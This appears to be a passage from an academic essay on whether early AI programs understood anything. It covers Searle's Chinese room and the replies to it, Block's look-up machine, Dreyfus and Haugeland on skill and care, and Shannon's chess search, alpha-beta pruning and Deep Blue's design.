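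McCarthy was right that a long text can't be interpreted in just any way. The record of a long chess game, for example, would be very hard to read as a plausible baseball match. But a structure can fit more than one subject. In one simple game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, this game is the same as noughts and crosses. A program that plays either game well therefore plays both, and its symbols don't determine whether they are about sums or lines.

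Even a unique interpretation would not refute Searle, since a coded letter may have only one sensible solution, but the letter does not understand it. McCarthy therefore applied the idea of a unique interpretation to the whole system, including its internal states and behaviour. He expected only one assignment of beliefs and goals to account for a large and varied body of behaviour. He thought it was then "optional" whether to say that the system really had those beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another. Searle would reply that he was asking what we ascribe to people when we say that they understand, not how we know about other minds. He thought that what we ascribe could not be the running of a program, since a program can run without understanding.

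Chess is a special case because its symbols hardly refer to anything outside the game. Knowing what "hamburger" means requires knowing something about food, whereas a bishop is just a piece that moves diagonally. ImperialViolet points out that we could rename the pieces, do without the board, keep every position in our heads as numbers and still be playing chess. A system that handles bishops correctly therefore already has much of what there is to know about them. The man in the chess room doesn't know that he is playing a game or that he is winning it, but he is missing less than the man in the Chinese room, and less than someone who used MYCIN's rules without knowing that "meningitis" is the name of a disease.

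### Whether the whole system understands

Many of Searle's critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this matters. They say he is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and that the system understands. Haugeland pointed out that the man does the work of a computer's processor, which carries out instructions, and that nobody had ever suggested the processor would understand. Kurzweil, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

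Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) with Robert Louis Stevenson's story of two personalities in one body. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He argued that Hyde doesn't know Chinese but Jekyll does, provided that Jekyll meets whatever other conditions there are for understanding. In his later letter, McCarthy added that computers do something similar all the time, when one program, called an interpreter, carries out another's instructions.

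Searle's inference has a gap, because something can be true of a process without being true of whatever carries it out. An interpreter, for example, may contain nothing about chess and still run a program that plays it. But playing chess may not require understanding, and the comparison gives no reason to believe that Jekyll understands anything. Searle complained that the only evidence for Jekyll's understanding was the quality of the Chinese answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute. He argued that the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But Searle was relying on what the man could find in his own mind, and his critics had never claimed that the man would find any understanding of Chinese there.

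Some critics also thought that the thought experiment seems convincing only because it is unrealistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999) that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of work and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper. When Kurzweil made a similar point, Searle replied that he had never supposed a man could really carry out the program, and that if one step gives no access to meaning, billions of steps don't either. This is not a safe principle in general, since no single neuron understands English. Searle treated brains differently on the grounds that neurons have physical powers, while a symbol's only power is to bring about the next step of the program.

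Searle also objected that the systems reply would give minds to far too many things. A stomach processes information at some level of description, so by the same reasoning it would understand. McCarthy answered that his test of usefulness excludes telephones and light switches, though thermostats sometimes pass it. For example, it can be useful to tell a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared such simple cases to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if no collection had more than one member. His test is a reasonable rule for when to speak of beliefs, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of which things have them.

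### A body for the program

Another reply, which Searle heard at Yale, was that the program needs a body. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* associates this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something because the two are causally connected in the right way.

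Searle first pointed out that this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because it makes understanding depend on more than the program. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes, and Searle concluded that the robot has no thoughts about anything. But defenders of the robot never said that its processor would know where its signals came from, so this answer works only if Searle is also right about the systems reply.

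Even if the reply is correct, it does little to show that the early programs understood anything, because none of them had a body. If symbols for diseases get their meaning from direct contact with sick people, MYCIN's symbols had only the meaning that people gave them. A camera and an arm would have made less difference to Deep Blue, because its symbols depended so little on anything outside the game.

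Searle's critics combined several of their replies and imagined a robot that behaved just like a person. Searle conceded that it would be rational, even irresistible, to believe that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would give up the belief on learning that a formal program produced its behaviour. But if McDermott was right about neurons, a full explanation of the brain would rule out our own minds in the same way. Searle avoided this result by insisting that brains have the right causal powers, but he admitted that science knew very little about how brains produce thought.

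### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block also thought that good answers are not enough, but for a different reason. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This idea refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

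Block described a machine that would pass such a test without any intelligence. Only a finite number of different typed conversations fit into an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way until the hour ends. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

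Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. He supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only had to be possible to refute it.

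He gave a more practical example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. Jones appears to hold his own against both, but they are really playing each other. His moves are as good as theirs, but we can't judge his understanding of chess from the moves alone. We also have to know how he chose them.

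Block thought that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and said that it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So on his view the difference between Deep Blue's search and Kasparov's thinking doesn't by itself count against the machine. He held that only some ways of producing good behaviour rule out intelligence, and that looking up every answer is one of them.

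*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine should be judged to lack intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, people who judge intelligence by behaviour have to observe more of it, but they don't have to examine the processes that produce it.

Block's example does not cover programs that compute their answers. When someone objected that any machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence, Block replied that a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. Deep Blue's makers had not stored a reply to every position that might arise, and they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. The Logic Theorist also had to search for its proofs. A chess program most resembles Block's machine when it plays opening moves that people have stored in it.

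A program that computes its answers may still not be intelligent. Block also imagined a computer that predicts everything a philosopher would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body. This computer doesn't look up answers, but he was inclined to say that it wasn't intelligent either. He said that his look-up machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could not say much about what this richness is. His argument is therefore a reason to examine how the early programs worked, but it doesn't establish exactly what to look for.

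### Which premise to reject, and on what evidence

Searle thinks the difference between looking up an answer and computing one is unimportant, because both are operations on symbols. His opponents disagree about where his argument fails. McCarthy and others who say the whole system understands reject the third premise, that manipulating symbols cannot be enough for meaning. Defenders of the robot reply accept that premise for symbols in a sealed room but think a program connected to the world is a different case. Others deny the second premise if "contents" means something beyond the brain's processing. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett claimed to have shown in 1987 that all three premises are false when read as the argument requires.

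Someone might also reject the first premise, at least for a program that is actually running, because a running program is a physical process with physical effects. In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that shaking a magnet in a dark room produces no visible light, even though light consists of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, understanding might consist of operations on symbols even if we see no understanding in a small room where someone manipulates them. Searle answered that magnets have physical powers, whereas symbols as such have none. If the hardware's physical powers produce understanding, then understanding doesn't come from the program, and strong AI is still false.

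Searle called the third premise a logical truth, so he did not expect any achievement by a computer to count against it. In 1999, he was willing to grant that all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power would come true. He wrote in reply to Kurzweil's letter that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is "no evidence at all" that it is conscious. By this standard, he would have had no reason to change his mind even if Deep Blue had won every game.

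Brain research might have more effect. If scientists could explain how people understand a sentence by describing only how signals are organised, it would be harder to believe that the brain's chemistry is essential. Searle would probably not have changed his mind even then. He had already considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes instead of using a computer, and he was sure that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

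Haugeland thought that the Chinese room was irrelevant and that the programs' actual record mattered more. Searle had argued that programs would understand nothing even if they worked very well. But the programs meant to understand ordinary language had not worked that well, and Haugeland wanted to know why.

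## The view that understanding needs skill, a world and something at stake

Dreyfus (1972) had already argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that AI's difficulties came from a belief researchers had inherited from a philosophical tradition going back to Plato, that understanding consists of applying rules to separate facts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks Euthyphro for a standard that would pick out every pious act. On Dreyfus's reading, Plato concluded that people know only what they can state in explicit definitions, so a cook who works by taste knows nothing. Later in the same tradition, Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as "nothing but reckoning", and Gottfried Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle their disputes by calculation.

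Dreyfus argued that people do not perceive isolated facts first and add significance afterwards. Someone who goes into a kitchen to make tea sees a kettle to fill and a tap to fill it from, without having to decide that the number of tiles on the wall is irrelevant. The kettle and tap stand out because she wants tea and has a body that can use them. Dreyfus gave a chapter each to the body, the situation and human needs, which he thought the rules left out.

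Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who wrote the book's preface, found it curious that, on this argument, digital computers are limited less by lacking a mind than by lacking a body. Dreyfus did not place the mind outside nature. He directed his criticism at digital computers, and allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body from parts sufficiently like a human being's. Other researchers were less polite than Oettinger. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a reply from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Dreyfus's earlier work, has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and, under it, one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus".

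### The problem of relevance

Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, proposed in 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language that has different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A human translator knows that a typical box would not fit inside a fountain pen, and so chooses the word for a playpen without having to think about it.

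A program could store the same knowledge. Three facts are enough: how big boxes are, how big fountain pens are, and that a thing must be smaller than whatever holds it. But the program has to find those three among everything it has stored about boxes and pens. Even 1,000 facts, which is very little to know about the world, can be combined into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

A programmer might therefore add a rule to compare sizes first whenever one thing is in another. Haugeland then puts another sentence in front: "They never found the microfilm." Now the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen after all. The programmer can write an exception for spies, but some further sentence will make that exception fail, and a conversation or short story can do so in more ways than anyone could list in advance.

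Haugeland knew of no argument that the problem was insoluble in principle. He based his conclusion on the record of researchers who tried to produce general intelligence by manipulating symbols. They had struggled with relevance for a generation from about 1970, with results he called "never better than dismal".

The narrow programs did not have to work out what was relevant because their designers had already done so. The best chess move depends only on the position and the rules, and MYCIN asked only the questions that its rules called for. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, describe the turn to medical diagnosis and similar fields as a retreat to areas that researchers could cut off from everyday common sense. If knowing what is relevant is a large part of understanding a subject, the designers supplied that part.

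Computers in general no longer have this difficulty. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, grants that large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, now handle such ambiguities well. He gave ChatGPT Haugeland's sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", and it correctly took "it" to mean the raincoat. These models run on digital computers and have no bodies, so Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that a machine needs a body to pick out what is relevant, though he was right that nobody could write down the rules for relevance. His defenders can still say that the models rely on what people with bodies have written.

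### From rules to skill

Dreyfus developed his positive account of expertise with his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research at Berkeley. They first set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1980), a report for the US Air Force with examples from chess, flying and learning a foreign language. They revised the stages for their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. In the later version, a chess player develops as follows.

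| Stage | How the player chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Novice | Adds up fixed values for the pieces and follows rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever the total favours her |
| Advanced beginner | Also recognises things that nobody can define exactly, such as a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Decides on a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignores whatever has no bearing on it |
| Proficient | Sees at once that she should attack, then calculates how |
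| Expert | Sees the move |

In the brothers' account, learning moves from general principles to particular cases, the reverse of the usual picture. They say the beginner works like a computer program, while the expert responds to a whole situation in light of tens of thousands of earlier ones.

Feeling becomes important at the third stage. A novice whose move fails can blame the rules. A competent player has chosen her own plan without being sure it was right, so she feels responsible, and she feels her mistakes "in the pit of the stomach". The brothers thought that further progress depends on staying emotionally involved. They describe a driver who overtakes dangerously and narrowly avoids an accident. If he coolly works out a stricter rule for overtaking, he will never be more than competent. If he lets the fright sink in without analysing it, he will be less likely to do it again in similar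 conditions, and after enough such experiences he may become an expert.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus placed expert systems at the third of their five stages of skill, "at best competent". Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, had complained that when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks knew it wasn't really true. Feigenbaum feared that the knowledge would reduce to "ten thousand special cases". The brothers replied that expertise consists of those special cases. They argued that experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned as students and no longer use, so a program built from these rules performs like a very fast and accurate student.

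Some experimental evidence supported their view that concrete experience is important. The 1980 report cites a puzzle in which people see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people find the answer, which is A and 7. In a later study, 24 people did a version about sorting post, where they had to check that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two got it right, compared with seven for a version with arbitrary symbols. The two versions have the same logical form, so people were not simply applying a rule of logic to whatever they were given, though they might have been applying a rule about letters and stamps.

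The whole account has the same weakness. Experts' unawareness of following rules doesn't show that they follow none, because, as McDermott had pointed out, people are unaware of most of what their brains do. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that the theory of unconscious rules is "not provably mistaken", but find it very implausible given how quickly and easily experts respond. According to the encyclopedia article *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, Gobet and Chassy also object that there is no evidence for distinct stages and that experts often do search ahead.

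The low ranking of expert systems also fits the results badly. MYCIN ran on physicians' rules, yet it performed about as well as physicians in the 1979 comparison. Deep Blue is a less direct counterexample, because the brothers had denied only that rules taken from experts could produce expert play. It beat the champion mainly by searching, without having the champion's skill.

### Stories that need a reader who cares

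Haugeland gave care a larger role than the Dreyfus brothers did. His 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" distinguished four kinds of holism, or ways in which understanding a part depends on understanding a whole.

The first kind applies to chess. To show that an unfamiliar machine plays chess, someone must find a consistent way to identify its inputs and outputs, translate the outputs into moves, and play against it. An output makes sense as a queen move only if earlier outputs made sense as other moves. The second kind is common sense, as in the raincoat example.

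The third concerns whole situations. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, reproduces Haugeland's story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and lets down a hook to rescue it. The hook catches on a rock, and he pulls until it breaks loose and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of his work. The reader has to infer his mistake and keep track of what he believes to see why he is proud.

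The fourth kind, existential holism, depends on the reader's sense of self. Haugeland had a friend whose tame white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and people passing by applauded. German has different words for sheepishness, depending on whether the person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the friend's embarrassment, and that only someone with a self that can be "awkwardly compromised" could appreciate it.

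Haugeland also used one of Aesop's fables. A snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. The farmer then proposes that they forget the matter, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A reader for whom no loss was worse than any other could follow the farmer's claim that they are even but would miss why the offer is hopeless. Haugeland concluded that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn", and that only a being that cares about who it is can read.

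These examples support two different claims. The first is that a machine without a self will get such stories wrong, for instance by choosing the wrong German word. This was a reasonable prediction in 1979, but it has not held up well, because a system trained on enough text can learn which word people use in such a passage. The second is that a machine would not understand the story even if it chose the right word. Even a very good translation cannot refute this claim, but people who defend it can no longer rely mainly on bad translations as evidence.

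Haugeland also made an exception that people who quote him often leave out. He thought most ordinary conversation is full of life's meanings, "apart from a few highly restricted domains", and he gave as examples playing chess, analysing mass spectra and booking airline tickets. DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's expert system, analysed mass spectra to work out the structure of molecules. The essay's argument is therefore about language, and Haugeland did not extend it to some of the tasks at which narrow programs did best.

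### Being answerable for mistakes

His later work closed part of this gap by asking how anything can be about anything. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he said that this amounts to asking how we can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. Calling a thought right would mean nothing if it could not have been wrong.

Haugeland took science as his example. Scientists' theories permit only some results, and their experiments may produce others, so there is always a risk that the two will conflict. Someone who didn't care about such a conflict could not be a scientist. Usually scientists can keep working until theory and observation agree. But sometimes this fails, and they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory, perhaps along with the work of a career. Haugeland called both the persistence and the willingness to give up a theory forms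 of responsibility. He thought that original intentionality, the kind that a thing does not borrow from anyone else, requires that at least some people sometimes have the second.

He did not think that following rules could amount to responsibility. People can refuse a rule because they believe they ought to, but a computer cannot refuse its highest-priority program. He considered the suggestion that a person's conscience is just another high-priority program and called it absurd, "even vile", which is more a protest than an argument. A better argument is that a person can ask whether her highest priority is the right one, although someone who thinks the brain is a kind of computer will say that she does this by running another process.

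On this later view, chess is no longer an exception. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that Haugeland distinguished the mundane skills of play, such as recognising a bishop and moving it diagonally, from constitutive skills, which let a player tell whether what happens on the board agrees with the rules. For example, a player might notice early in a game that both her bishops are on white squares. This is impossible unless she has promoted a pawn, so if she hasn't, and she cares about playing chess, she will stop the game and find out what went wrong.

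A program can also reject an impossible position. But if its programmers had entered the wrong rule for bishops, it would have enforced that rule just as consistently, and the mistake would have been theirs. A child whose father had taught her the wrong rule would have enforced it too. Haugeland's defenders must say that the child could discover the mistake and mind having made it. Engineers might give a machine the ability to discover its mistakes, so the defence depends on whether minding adds anything to the ability to discover and correct them.

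### Wanting and judging

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, thought Deep Blue could not have a mind because it cared about nothing. He wrote in Time magazine before the last game of the 1997 match, when Deep Blue and Kasparov were level. Like Searle, he compared Deep Blue to a calculator, which nobody credits with a mind for doing arithmetic. He asked how something that "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing" could have a mind. He argued that Deep Blue played to win, but not because it wanted to, and that it would not be sad if it lost.

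Gelernter answered the objection that the brain is also a machine by saying that the brain can create an "I" because of its material or its arrangement. He also thought that much of human thought consists of stringing memories together, often through the emotions they share, so even a convincing imitation of thought would need to imitate emotion.

The question about wanting is evidence that Deep Blue lacked understanding only if understanding requires a mind that wants things, as Gelernter assumes. People also dispute whether searching for checkmate is itself a modest form of wanting.

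Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, tried to explain what care contributes to thought in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement. On his account, someone who judges deliberates about the world itself as well as her representation of it, accepts the world as the final test of that representation, and takes responsibility for getting it right. Following Haugeland, Smith held that judgement requires giving a damn.

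The distinction is easiest to see when a representation is wrong. A physician who reads that a walking, talking patient has no red blood cells will doubt the laboratory, because she knows that the figure is supposed to describe the man in front of her. A program that only reckons will use the figure unless someone has given it a rule against impossible values. But the physician may need only knowledge to see that the figure is absurd, and care more directly explains why she then calls the laboratory.

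### Care as a change in the ability itself

Lemelin starts from the fact that machines now pass the tests that Haugeland set for them. Language models follow rules of conversation, handle ambiguity and keep track of a plot, so they appear to satisfy the first three holisms. Lemelin rejects the view that they therefore have most of what understanding requires and lack only care. He calls this view additive because it treats understanding as a collection of abilities to which one can add another.

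Lemelin adapts the term from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who wrote about perception in people and animals. On an additive view, people perceive just as animals do and also have reason. Boyle argued that reason changes what perceiving is, so human and animal perception share a general structure but not a common part. Lemelin thinks that care changes understanding in the same way. He therefore rejects the familiar comparison with flight. Even if a machine handles a text as well as a person does, he thinks it does not have the same ability in another form.

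His reasons come from Martin Heidegger, for whom care is the basic structure of human existence. A person finds herself with a past she didn't choose, is busy with things in the present, and is always heading towards something she might become. Lemelin matches these with Haugeland's first three holisms, assigning fixed rules to the present, inherited common sense to the past, and guesses about where a story is going to the future. For a person, they are aspects of one life and cannot be separated. A biologist looking at a dividing cell brings to it her training and her hopes for her work, and she may have to give up either if the cell doesn't behave as it should. Lemelin claims that nothing is present to a language model in this way, since it has no world that could collapse.

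In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman defended something close to the additive view. He argued that even computers without AI programs have a significant part of what makes up human understanding, and that asking whether they really understand is arguing about definitions, although an ethical question remains.

Lemelin's version of the view explains why adding a few more abilities to a program never satisfies its critics, but it is harder to test. Haugeland and Dreyfus could point to things that the programs of their day failed to do, and a success could count against them. If two systems can give the same answers and still have altogether different abilities, the case for the difference has to come from Heidegger's account of human life, and someone who doubts that account has little reason to accept the conclusion. Defenders of the transformative view also need to show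 that care changes every kind of understanding, which Boyle's general point about reason and perception does not establish.

### Proofs, endgames and people

A student who is bored and cares about nothing that day can still follow the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the proof need not matter to her afterwards. Any odd number is one more than an even number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, or 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even.

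Endgames seem similar. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king on e7. White wins if Black has to move, but can only draw if White has to move. A retired player who no longer cares who wins can still explain that the side to move must give way to the other king. He may once have needed to care in order to learn this, as the Dreyfus brothers thought, but caring need not be part of the ability he acquired.

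Haugeland's best reply to these examples is that someone can care about being right without caring about the result. If the student would have been equally content with 2(*a* + *b*) + 1 as the last line, she was copying symbols, not following the proof. To follow it, she has to treat each step as something that could be wrong, and reject it if it is. Even a bored student does this, and so does the retired player when he corrects someone who gets the endgame wrong.

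The best reply is that a proof-checking program also rejects 2(*a* + *b*) + 1. It doesn't mind the mistake, but minding seems to make no difference to which steps one accepts, how one explains them or what one does when they fail. If so, the fact that the student minds is no evidence that she grasps the proof. Haugeland can answer that the program's standards belong to its makers, but that concerns who is responsible for them. For proofs and endgames, the reply seems stronger than his answer. The early programs may still not have understood proofs or endgames, since they may have lacked something other than care.

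Understanding people is a harder case for those who think care is unnecessary. An anthropologist can learn what counts as an insult in a society whose sense of honour she doesn't share, and predict quarrels better than some of its members. But she has presumably been hurt by something herself, and can draw on that experience. Someone who had never minded anything could learn that people blush when they have to take down their jeans in public, and even that others find it funny, without seeing what there was to blush about. When the thing to be understood is how something matters to someone, understanding is hard to separate from experience, so it is hard to maintain that this person lacks only experience.

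Medicine contains both sorts of question. An indifferent expert could know perfectly well which drugs kill a given organism, much as with the endgame, but not why one patient would rather risk a longer illness than take a drug that might damage her hearing.

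## Chess: does it matter how the move is found?

A retired player can understand an endgame without caring who wins, so Deep Blue may have understood chess even if it had nothing at stake. A more common objection is that Deep Blue found its moves in the wrong way. Kasparov took this objection seriously because he had admired one of Deep Blue's moves and later learned why the machine made it.

### Shannon's plan

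Several years before any computer played a full game of chess, Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained how one could do it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He chose the game partly because people believed that playing it well takes thinking. A good program, he argued, would force them either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking.

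Shannon ruled out following every line of play to the end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a game of 40 moves by each side has 10^120 possible lines. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every possible position, the chess counterpart of Block's look-up machine, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

Shannon's computer would instead look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that rates how good a position is for one side. His sample formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, such as having no friendly pawn on either side, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, he is a point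 behind. But if Black also has two more weak pawns than White, and White has five more legal moves than Black, White gains 1.5 points and is half a point ahead.

The computer assumes that Black will always pick the reply with the lowest score. It therefore gives each white move the score of that reply, and plays the move with the highest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Programmers call this procedure minimax. To look further ahead, the computer starts from the last positions it can reach and works backwards in the same way.

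Shannon described two ways to decide which lines to follow. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a million positions a second. A type B program ignores moves that look pointless. It follows checks, captures and threats until the position is quiet, because the formula is useless halfway through an exchange. Just after White takes a queen, he seems to be nine points ahead, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return.

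Shannon expected the selective program to play better, and noted that a master in one experiment had considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. But he did not think a machine had to play like a master to play well, and he did not want to design the program "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising situations, so he thought they should calculate more than people do.

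### Skipping moves without risk

A program can get the same result as a full search without looking at every position. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The program has found that Black's replies to A lead to scores of 3, 5 and 8, so A guarantees White at least 3. The first reply to B that it examines leads to a score of 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less if White plays B. If the other replies lead to 20 and 50, Black will not choose them, and if one leads to −10, B is even worse. White should play A either way, so the program can skip the other replies to B.

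This is alpha-beta pruning, named after the two numbers the program uses to track what each side can already guarantee. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, dates the idea's first appearance in print to 1958 and mentions an account that traces it to McCarthy's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The saving can be enormous. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply. If every position offers *W* moves and a program looks *D* ply ahead, a full search ends in *W*^*D* positions. Alpha-beta gives the same answer, and if the program always happens to examine the best move first, it has to score only

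*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down. Marsland puts *W* at about 35 for chess. At a depth of 6, a full search has 35^6, or 1,838,265,625, final positions, while the best case for alpha-beta is 35^3 + 35^3 − 1, or 85,749. At a million positions a second, half an hour's work takes less than a tenth of a second. Real programs do not know the best move in advance, so they save less. In the small example, a program that came to the reply worth 2 last would have saved nothing. Programmers therefore make their programs try likely moves, such as captures, first.

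Simon and Dennett pointed out that Deep Blue, like Kasparov, did not examine the whole tree. But a player usually ignores a move because it looks bad, and is occasionally wrong. Alpha-beta pruning skips a move only when the scores already found prove that it cannot affect the choice. The proof doesn't depend on anything about chess and would also hold for a tree of random numbers. This kind of pruning is therefore poor evidence that a program has a player's sense of where to look.

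Selective programs, which dropped unpromising moves as Shannon had recommended, sometimes dropped an important one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers mostly preferred selective programs until the 1970s, when faster computers and better methods made full searches stronger. *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* calls it unfortunate that the success of full searches reduced interest in selective programs.

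Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, observed in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that programs had hardly improved since 1968 and concluded that the popular approach was near its limits. He objected to using search to discover good moves rather than to check moves that chess knowledge had suggested. His own program followed only two or three moves from each position, so it could look 10 ply ahead when the best others looked 5, but he admitted that it did not play good chess overall. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by using search in the way Berliner had opposed.

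### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue grew out of a student project that Feng-hsiung Hsu began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that played in 1997. The machine had 480 chips built only for chess, with 16 controlled by each of its 30 processors. One processor examined the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a little further. The chips searched the last four or five ply, followed any captures still in progress and scored the final positions.

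People have published very different figures for the machine's speed, mostly because they were measuring different things.

| Positions per second | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 million | One chip |
| About 1 billion | All 480 chips working at full speed without interruption |
| 330 million | The highest speed that the machine sustained in the 1997 match |
| Nearly 200 million | Typical speed in quiet positions |
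| 126 million | Average in the 1997 match, for searches of more than a minute |
| About 100 million | Average in positions with long forcing lines |
| 50 to 100 million | The 1996 machine |

The usual figure of 200 million positions per second is therefore fair for quiet positions but too high for the match as a whole. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* gives it as an average, about a fifth of the possible peak. Even these speeds overstate the benefit of the extra chips, because chips working at the same time often examine positions that a single chip would have skipped. Campbell and colleagues put the whole system's efficiency at roughly 8 to 12 per cent, so the 480 chips did the useful work of about 40 to 60.

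In three minutes, Deep Blue could search all moves to an average depth of about 12 ply. Its builders did not think this was enough. One of their earlier machines had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly seen further ahead, and they knew that strong players can calculate forcing lines to depths that no uniform search will reach. So they made the program search some lines beyond the normal depth. It gave a line credit when, for example, a player had only one good move or faced a serious threat, and it extended the line once the credit was high enough. To detect a threat, the program could skip the player's turn and check whether he then quickly lost. In two positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine searched all moves to 12 ply and some lines to an estimated 40.

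Deep Blue was selective mainly in what it examined further, whereas Simon claimed that it was selective because it discarded useless possibilities. Its builders left out the main risky kinds of pruning to guard against simple mistakes. Choosing what to examine further is still a kind of knowing where to look, and it depended on facts about chess. Campbell and colleagues remark that positions with only one good move are just the ones in which grandmasters calculate very deeply.

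The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 patterns. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others combined several facts. For example, chess books advise players to put rooks on open files, which are columns of the board with no pawns in the rook's way. For each file, the chip checked which pawns were in the way, what protected them and how close the file was to the centre. If the pawn in front of a rook might leave the file by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value it would get on an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

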